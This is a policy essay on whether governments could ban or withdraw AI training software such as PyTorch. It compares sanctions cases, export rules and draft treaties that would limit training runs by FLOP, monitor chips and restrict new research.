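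In November 2024 a US appeals court ruled that the Treasury had exceeded its powers by sanctioning the Tornado Cash programs. The sanctions law covers property, and the court held that programs nobody can own or control are not property. The Treasury lifted the sanctions in March 2025. The programs had kept running while the sanctions were in force, although fewer people used them at first. A Dutch court sentenced one developer, Alexey Pertsev, to more than five years in prison in 2024 for money laundering, and in August 2025 a New York jury convicted another, Roman Storm, of conspiring to run an unlicensed money-transmitting business. Prosecuting the people who maintain a program can discourage others from taking over their work, even when nobody can stop the program.

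Sanctions can also cut off a code host's users. In July 2019 GitHub began restricting accounts in Iran, Syria and Crimea to comply with US sanctions. Users lost access to private repositories and paid services, some without warning, but could still use public repositories. An Iranian programmer could download PyTorch but might lose access to their own unpublished work. In January 2021 GitHub announced that it had obtained a US licence to offer its full service in Iran. Sanctions have also affected maintainers. In October 2024 the developers of the Linux kernel removed about a dozen Russians from their list of maintainers, citing compliance requirements. Those programmers could still copy and change Linux.

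### Policy on open AI models

The US government has come closest to controlling AI software with rules on model weights. In January 2025 the Commerce Department issued the AI diffusion rule, which would have required a licence to export the weights of the most advanced closed models, those trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The rule excluded models whose weights were already public and closed models weaker than the best open one. It placed no new controls on frameworks or training libraries. In May 2025 the department announced that it was rescinding the rule, two days before companies had to start complying with most of it.

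The debate returned in the summer of 2026, mainly because of Chinese open-weight models. An Atlantic Council article that opposes a ban describes the industry's response. NVIDIA, Microsoft, Dell and other companies defended open-weight models in a letter of 24 July. On 22 July, the start-up investor Y Combinator and 178 founders and companies wrote that losing access to these models would raise costs for American start-ups. They cited a survey in which nearly half of founders used such models in their products.

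In August the White House left open models out of its AI policy framework, under which companies can voluntarily submit closed models for government review before release. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* reported that nothing in the policy restricts open models after release, and that the White House does not plan to publish the text. For Chinese models, the administration has considered adding the developers to the Entity List, and allowing American companies to host the models only if they guarantee security and accept liability for breaches.

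All these options concern models. In 2025, Senator Josh Hawley introduced a bill to ban AI imports from China and AI exports to it. The bill was broad enough that it might have covered frameworks such as Baidu's PaddlePaddle or even PyTorch, but Congress did not pass it. The European Union's AI Act mentions open-source tools and components only to exempt their developers from some of the duties it places on suppliers.

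China restricts technology exports through a government catalogue. In 2020 it added several AI technologies, including personalised recommendation systems like TikTok's. Companies now need permission to transfer these abroad. The government has not used the catalogue to stop companies publishing frameworks, and Huawei later announced that it would open CANN. The controls on rare-earth technology that China announced in October 2025 expressly excluded technology already in the public domain, much as US controls do. But officials could still stop a company from publishing the next version of its software.

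A government has much more power over a model that runs only on its owner's servers. According to *The Framework Transfers, the Leverage Doesn’t*, an opinion article from the Australian Institute of International Affairs, the US Commerce Department forced Anthropic to suspend its most capable models in June 2026, and the company could comply only by disabling them for everyone. Because the source is an opinion article, these details are less certain than those of the court cases. But the method is plausible, because customers send requests to Anthropic's computers and have no copy of the weights. An order to the PyTorch Foundation could not disable the copies of PyTorch on users' own machines.

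### Banning publication, hosting, possession or use

A government that wanted to go further could ban different activities, and each ban would reach different people.

| Activity banned | Who would have to comply | Copies left |
|---|---|---|
| Publishing new versions | Stewards and contributors in that country | All existing copies, and new versions from abroad |
| Hosting | Code hosts, registries, mirrors and public archives in that country | Private copies and public copies abroad |
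| Possession | Everyone in that country with a copy | Hidden copies and copies abroad |
| Use in large training runs | Owners of large clusters, cloud companies and their customers | All copies, all of them lawful |

A ban on publishing new versions would be the easiest to enforce against the four main projects, because their stewards are well known and based in the United States. It would also face the strongest free-speech objection there, because it would stop people from publishing their own work. Its effects would grow slowly, as new chips arrived that the old versions did not support. Developers in China or Europe could add that support to their own forks unless their governments passed the same ban.

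A hosting ban would quickly remove the most convenient copies. GitHub can disable thousands of repositories at once, as it does after copyright complaints, and many hosts would obey without going to court. Deciding what to ban would be harder. Scientists use JAX for physics simulations as well as neural networks, and both uses rely on the same automatic differentiation. A definition covering every program that can train a neural network would include Karpathy's 200-line Python program, while one that named Megatron and DeepSpeed would miss the same methods in PyTorch.

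In 2007 Germany made it a crime to produce, obtain or distribute hacking tools, defined as programs whose purpose is to commit certain computer crimes. Security researchers feared that the law would cover the tools they used to test their own networks. In 2009 the Federal Constitutional Court decided that the law covers a program only if its developers intended it for crime, not merely because criminals could use it. A training library would almost never meet that test, because most people who write or download one have lawful purposes.

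A ban on possessing the software would intrude most on private life. American courts have allowed the government to punish private possession of information in only a few areas, such as images of child sexual abuse. To enforce the ban, police would have to search laptops, university servers and old backups, and many people would not know that a container image on their disk included PyTorch. Large companies would probably delete their copies to avoid prosecution. Someone who planned to train a model in secret would have a strong reason to keep a copy, which would fit on a memory stick.

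A ban on use would avoid most of these problems, because it would regulate what people did with the software. The Atlantic Council article recommends this general approach, "conduct, not code". The law could require permission for any training run above a certain number of FLOP, whatever software the developer used. Far fewer people have thousands of AI chips than have a copy of PyTorch, so inspectors would have fewer places to check. But every copy would stay lawful, and anyone who secretly assembled enough chips would already have the software to use them.

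## What do proposals to restrain AI ask of software, and what would withdrawing it achieve?

Supporters of restraining AI have already drafted treaties. The most detailed, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, November 2025), would ban large training runs and some kinds of new research. Scher and colleagues work for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit that studies the dangers of advanced AI. They define superintelligence as AI that is substantially smarter than people at all cognitive tasks, and they fear that it would wipe out humanity if companies built it with today's methods. The United States and China would lead a coalition of states to enforce the treaty, though Scher and colleagues accept that the political will for it does not yet exist.

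An earlier version, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, is on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by MIRI's Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares.

### The rules for a training run

Both drafts sort training runs by total FLOP and set the same limits.

| Total FLOP | Rule | Example of a run this size |
|---|---|---|
| Below 10²² | No approval needed | *llm.c*'s small GPT-2, about 7 × 10¹⁸ |
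| 10²² to 10²⁴ | Approval and monitoring | GPT-3, about 3 × 10²³ |
| Above 10²⁴ | Banned | DeepSeek-V3, about 3 × 10²⁴ |

The treaty would set a lower cap of 10²³ FLOP on post-training, the further training of a finished model. Any training of a model that existed before the treaty would count as post-training. The treaty's technical body could change the caps and make exceptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars.

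Under the November draft, a government must report each training run in the middle band before it starts, and include all the training code and data and an estimate of the FLOP. American and Chinese inspectors visit the data centre and check that the code uses only methods from an approved list, the AI Technique Whitelist. Either country can refuse. During the run, the developer can make only small changes that the technical body has approved in advance. The technical body can ask for copies of the model during training, and can pause the run if the model shows worrying abilities.

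Article IV of the book's draft also requires developers to submit their training code, but it has no list of approved methods. If the treaty's agency doesn't respond within 30 days, the developer may go ahead, unless the agency has asked for more time.

These rules would be easier to enforce if the public software stayed available. Inspectors who know PyTorch and Megatron could compare a developer's copy with the published version by its hash and read only the changes. If the public libraries disappeared, every company would have its own replacement, and inspectors would have to read each one in full. Scher and colleagues also suggest that inspectors rerun some of a data centre's declared work to check the declaration, which would require the same software.

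### Old code and banned research

None of the November draft's fifteen articles requires anyone to recall or delete existing code. Its appendices, which cover preparations, phasing in the rules and the search for chips, don't require this either, and neither do the articles of the book's draft.

Article VIII comes closest to a recall. It forbids governments from assisting or sharing banned research, including by "hosting", "teaching" or "publishing" it. Most existing training software, such as old copies of Megatron, should be safe from this rule because the article's first category covers only improvements to training methods. But another category covers distributed or decentralised training methods that would let someone develop superintelligence outside monitored facilities, and its wording is not limited to new methods. If the technical body placed a published method in this category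 and classed it as banned, GitHub might have to take down an old repository.

Scher and colleagues are more explicit about old models. They count between 50 and 100 models trained with more than 10²⁴ FLOP by mid-2025, many of them with public weights. They think stopping people from using these models is not feasible, so they propose limiting further training instead. The same reasoning applies at least as well to frameworks and training libraries, which are much smaller than the weights and have more copies.

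The main precedent for the research ban is the secrecy of nuclear weapons design. Under the US Atomic Energy Act of 1946, information about making atomic weapons is secret from the moment somebody thinks of it, even if they have never worked for the government. Officials decide what people may publish. In 1979 the government tried to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article about the hydrogen bomb, but it dropped the case after a newspaper published similar information. The Supreme Court therefore never decided whether this kind of secrecy is constitutional. The precedent supports controls on unpublished research better than a recall, because the government stopped pursuing the case once the information was public.

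### Why the treaty controls chips

The treaty relies on chips because inspectors can find and count them, whereas a copy of the software stack fits on a memory stick. NVIDIA designs most AI chips, the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures nearly all of the most advanced ones, and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of a machine that TSMC needs. NVIDIA's H100 chip uses 700 watts, so a data centre with 100,000 of them needs 70 megawatts before cooling. Satellite images show the power lines for such a site.

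Every group of chips with more computing power than 16 H100s would have to be in a declared and monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect very few private individuals. Scher and colleagues chose the number by calculating how long such a group would need to reach the FLOP limits. They assume that the chips use 8-bit numbers, which double an H100's peak to about 1.98 × 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, and that the software achieves 50% of the peak:

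16 × 1.98 × 10¹⁵ × 0.50 ≈ 1.58 × 10¹⁶ FLOP per second

10²² ÷ (1.58 × 10¹⁶) ≈ 630,000 seconds ≈ 7.3 days

10²⁴ ÷ (1.58 × 10¹⁶) ≈ 63 million seconds ≈ 2 years

An owner of 16 H100s could therefore reach the monitored level in a week, but would need two years for a banned run. A cluster of 1,000 chips could do the banned run in 12 days, and one of 10,000 in a little over a day, so inspectors would start with the largest sites. The plan is to monitor all clusters of more than 10,000 chips from the first day, those above 1,000 by the tenth day and those above 100 by the hundredth. Article V gives governments 120 days to find and declare every cluster of more than 16 chips, but according to an appendix, the search for the smallest clusters is expected to take up to two years.

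The 50% in this calculation depends on good software. With a poor replacement that achieved 10%, the same 16 chips would need 37 days to reach the monitored level and ten years to reach the banned one. If the government could eliminate the public libraries, the chip limit would become about five times as strong against anyone who had to rely on such a replacement, but no stronger against anyone who had kept a copy.

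### Why the treaty restricts new research

A limit on FLOP gets weaker as training methods improve, because developers need less computation to reach the same capability. Scher and colleagues use an estimate that the requirement falls threefold each year. At that rate, a capability that takes 10²⁴ FLOP today would take far less in five years:

10²⁴ ÷ 3⁵ = 10²⁴ ÷ 243 ≈ 4 × 10²¹ FLOP

That is less than half of the monitored level, so a developer could train the model without telling anyone. The 16 H100s that need two years today would finish in three days. The technical body could lower the limits to keep up, but then inspectors would have to watch smaller and smaller groups of chips. Scher and colleagues warn that ordinary home computers would eventually become dangerous. They doubt that anyone could monitor those computers, and they think it would be morally wrong to try.

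The threefold figure comes from Ho and colleagues' 2024 study of progress in language models, which estimates that the computation needed for a given performance halves every 8 months. The true period could be anywhere from about 5 to 14 months, so a 10²⁴ run would drop to the monitored level in about three to eight years. During the period studied, researchers had more chips every year to test their ideas on, so progress would probably slow under a treaty even without a research ban.

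Progress also sometimes jumps ahead of the average rate. Ho and colleagues estimate that the transformer alone reduced the required computation by a factor of about 7, equivalent to nearly two years of ordinary progress. Another jump of that size would leave the technical body little time to adjust its limits.

A research ban would be useful even if it only slowed progress. The time until a 10²⁴ run shrinks to 10²² is

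years = log 100 ÷ log r

where r is the factor by which the requirement falls each year. If r is 3, the limit lasts 4.2 years. If the ban reduces r to 1.5, it lasts 11 years, and at 1.2 it lasts 25.

With frozen software, r would be close to 1. Someone who trained a model in 2036 with 2026 copies of PyTorch and Megatron would get about the same result from 10²⁴ FLOP as a developer gets today. The risk from old copies therefore stays roughly constant, while the risk from better methods grows every year. This is the main reason for a restraint regime to focus on new research and leave the old copies alone.

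Freezing the software would not stop all progress, because better training data can improve a model without any change to the code. Both drafts count selecting and generating data among the methods for creating frontier models, and the November draft's whitelist would cover them in monitored runs.

### Is maintenance restricted research?

Even a treaty that froze training methods would have to allow some maintenance, such as security fixes. The two drafts put the boundary in different places. *Article VIII* of the book's draft restricts any improvement to frontier methods that increases a model's capabilities or makes AI development more efficient. Its list of frontier methods includes "parallelism strategies", or ways of dividing a model among chips, which is the main purpose of Megatron and DeepSpeed. The article also restricts all "distributed" training methods, a term engineers use for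 almost any training on several chips.

The November draft is narrower. It restricts an improvement only if it would significantly raise capabilities towards superintelligence or "dramatically reduce the computational resources required", and distributed methods only if they would allow dangerous development outside monitored sites. Neither draft discusses particular software changes, but their wording suggests the following results.

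| Change | Book's draft | November draft |
|---|---|---|
| Security fix | Allowed | Allowed |
| Rebuild for a new version of Python | Allowed | Allowed |
| Port to a different chip | Restricted if it makes training more efficient | Probably allowed |
| Kernel that doubles the speed of one operation | Restricted | Probably allowed |
| Much faster way of dividing a model among chips | Restricted | Unclear |
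| Fix for a bug that made models learn badly | Restricted | Allowed unless the gain is significant |

Whether work on speed is restricted depends on what "computational resources" means. If it means FLOP, almost none of this work is restricted, because a faster kernel does the same arithmetic in less time. If it means chips and time, the consortium that sped up its training fourteen-fold on the JUPITER supercomputer may have done restricted research, although it did not change what the model learned from each token.

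Measuring resources in FLOP suits the treaty's purpose better. Software that already uses 50% of a chip's peak can at most become twice as fast, so the two-year run on 16 H100s could never take less than one year on the same chips with the same number format. Methods that reduce the FLOP needed for a capability have no known limit, and they cause the erosion that Scher and colleagues fear. Large speed gains still matter to inspectors, because they let a small cluster do the work of a bigger one. A sensible rule might allow kernels and ports up to the efficiency that the best public software has already reached, and require a review for anything beyond it.

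Bug fixes are harder to classify. Engineers at Hugging Face found that parts of their model had started as copies of one another, and they fixed what was a plain mistake. The fix also gave them a better model for the same number of FLOP, which is what a research ban aims to prevent. Punishing them would be absurd, but a developer could also describe a real discovery as a bug fix.

Ports to new chips would become less common under the treaty, because both drafts also restrict the design of better AI chips. Factories could keep making existing designs, which old software already supports. Engineers would mostly need ports to move between existing chips, for instance from NVIDIA's to Google's.

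Both drafts have a procedure for doubtful cases. A research division would answer questions from researchers and sort restricted work into "banned" and "controlled". Researchers could continue controlled work if they let the division monitor and review it. Maintainers could submit doubtful changes to the division before publishing them. But PyTorch's contributors made 2,995 changes between two recent versions. If only one in a hundred needed a decision, the division would have to make about 30 decisions for each release of that one framework. It would need experienced engineers and a way to let urgent security fixes through at once.

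Reviewers could do this work for a few official repositories, where every proposed change is public. If governments withdrew those repositories, companies and universities would maintain their own forks in private, and the division would have to find and review hundreds of them. A regime that wanted to control improvements would therefore have a reason to keep PyTorch's official repository open.

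AI agents make this boundary harder to enforce. In August 2025, Scher and colleagues concentrated on training because they judged that existing models were not obviously capable of doing much to advance the creation of superintelligence through ordinary use. In 2026, agents wrote the framework VibeTensor and rewrote Bun. An inspector who monitors researchers might miss an improvement made by a model running in a permitted data centre.

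### How software shortens breakout time

Breakout time is how long a violator needs to reach a forbidden capability after deciding to break the rules. The term comes from nuclear arms control. The 2015 agreement with Iran aimed to keep the country at least a year away from having enough material for a bomb. A longer breakout time gives other countries more time to notice and respond.

A country that broke an AI treaty would need chips, electricity, data, skilled people and software. Suppose it had 10,000 H100s and the forbidden capability required 10²⁶ FLOP. At the speed in MIRI's calculation, training would take about 117 days. If the country had lost all its software, its engineers would first need a few months to write a working replacement. If the replacement were a fifth as fast, training would take 19 months instead of four, unless the engineers made it faster along the way.

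Losing the software could thus add more than a year. But a country with 10,000 H100s would already have the software installed, and probably backed up, so deleting PyTorch from GitHub would not delay it. A group that obtained chips and had never used them for AI would lose some time, but only if it could not get a copy from anyone else.

Losing the software would matter even less if the chips were gone too. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the world had dismantled its AI chips and the factories that make them, a country might need a decade or more to build the necessary infrastructure. Programmers could rewrite the software many times over in that time, so losing it would lengthen breakout time only where chips were already available.

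Scher and colleagues considered destroying the existing chips for this reason but decided against it, because people could still use them to run existing models. Under their draft treaty, a country must give 12 months' notice before leaving, and must then give up its large clusters and chip-making equipment or make them permanently unusable. The draft does not list software among the things to surrender.

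Real violators would need more than one training run, because no one knows how to build superintelligence. They would have to do their own research, which could take longer than everything else. A saved copy of Megatron would let them begin experiments on the first day, but they would still have to work out which experiments to try.

### Do other plans need control of software?

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, reject voluntary pauses by companies as a solution. They expect the great powers to restrain each other by threatening to sabotage any project that might give one country control over the others. Governments would also keep dangerous AI away from terrorists and small hostile states. Hendrycks and colleagues propose tracking AI chips as governments track enriched uranium, because chips, unlike algorithms and data, are physical objects.

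They do want to protect some information, mainly model weights and unpublished research ideas. They say that publishing the weights of a model that can help terrorists build a biological weapon is irreversible. They would secure the weights against terrorists and disloyal employees but not against the best foreign spies, because stopping those spies could take years and drive many of the foreign researchers out of American companies. They don't propose recalling public frameworks, and by their own argument a recall would come too late.

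Their examples of sabotage include deleting a rival's code. Deletion would hurt a project that had no backup of its private code, but the project could download the public code again or restore it from a disk. Damage to chips or power plants would cause a much longer delay.

Scher and colleagues consider a halt the only acceptable protection against AI that escapes human control. Their draft treaty also allows sabotage and military strikes, but only as a last resort against someone who is developing superintelligence in violation of it. Hendrycks and colleagues rely mainly on the threat of sabotage, which they expect to give governments the leverage to demand inspections. Both plans try to control chips and new ideas but leave existing software libraries alone.

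Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, asks how such a treaty should end. Finke assumes a limit on training computation like MIRI's and notes that the limit would not pause AI by itself, because data and algorithms would keep improving. Finke recommends a treaty that runs for a fixed period, after which a new organisation sets the conditions for relaxing the limit. A country could leave in extraordinary circumstances with four months' notice. Finke bases the notice period on the fastest construction of a large AI data centre so far, so that members could respond if an outsider started to build one.

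If a treaty might end, withdrawing software has a disadvantage compared with a FLOP limit. A government can relax the limit by changing a number, but it could not easily bring back a community of maintainers after several years without a public project. Finke also warns that developers who expected the treaty to expire could use the last months to prepare for faster development, for example by saving up better training methods to use as soon as the limit rose. Removing old code would not prevent this. MIRI would address the problem by restricting the research itself and giving the treaty no end date, but Finke's emphasis on national sovereignty suggests that governments would find such a treaty harder to accept.

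The campaign group PauseAI (2024) has a simpler plan with a higher limit. It would allow developers to train general AI systems more powerful than GPT-4 only if they could guarantee the systems' safety. One of its criteria for such a system is a training run of more than 10²⁵ FLOP. In the long term, it would also consider limits on publishing new training algorithms and methods for running models more efficiently. It does not propose recalling published code.

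PauseAI suggests these limits because a newly published algorithm can suddenly make training much more efficient, as the transformer did. It suggests that governments could enforce a ban on publication as they already do for other illegal information, such as some pornography. The comparison shows that such bans are legally possible, but it is weak because most readers of a paper on training algorithms have a lawful purpose, and an American ban would have to survive the courts' protection of source code as speech. PauseAI could reply that it suggests limits only for the rare discoveries that would make training much cheaper, but officials would still have to recognise such a discovery before publication.

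Some critics think any pause will fail because the knowledge has already spread. In *Why AI Will Save the World* (2023), the investor Marc Andreessen argued that AI, unlike plutonium, is made of mathematics and code. He wrote that anyone can learn AI from free courses and papers and can use open-source programs, so stopping it would take totalitarian control over the world's computers.

Andreessen is right about the knowledge and the code, but training a large model also takes chips. MIRI calculates that someone with $500,000 worth of H100s would need two years for a 10²⁴ FLOP training run. A government can therefore enforce a limit on large training runs by inspecting data centres rather than every laptop, even if everything Andreessen says about open-source software is true.

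This limit may not last. If methods keep improving threefold each year, as MIRI's own figures suggest, knowledge and ordinary computers will eventually be enough. The question is then whether governments can slow new research. Scher and colleagues are hopeful because relatively few people do this work. They estimate that the top AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, compared with millions or tens of millions of people who have basic knowledge of AI, and they expect most researchers to obey the law. But they admit that a few people with common hardware could work on a different approach to AI without anyone noticing.
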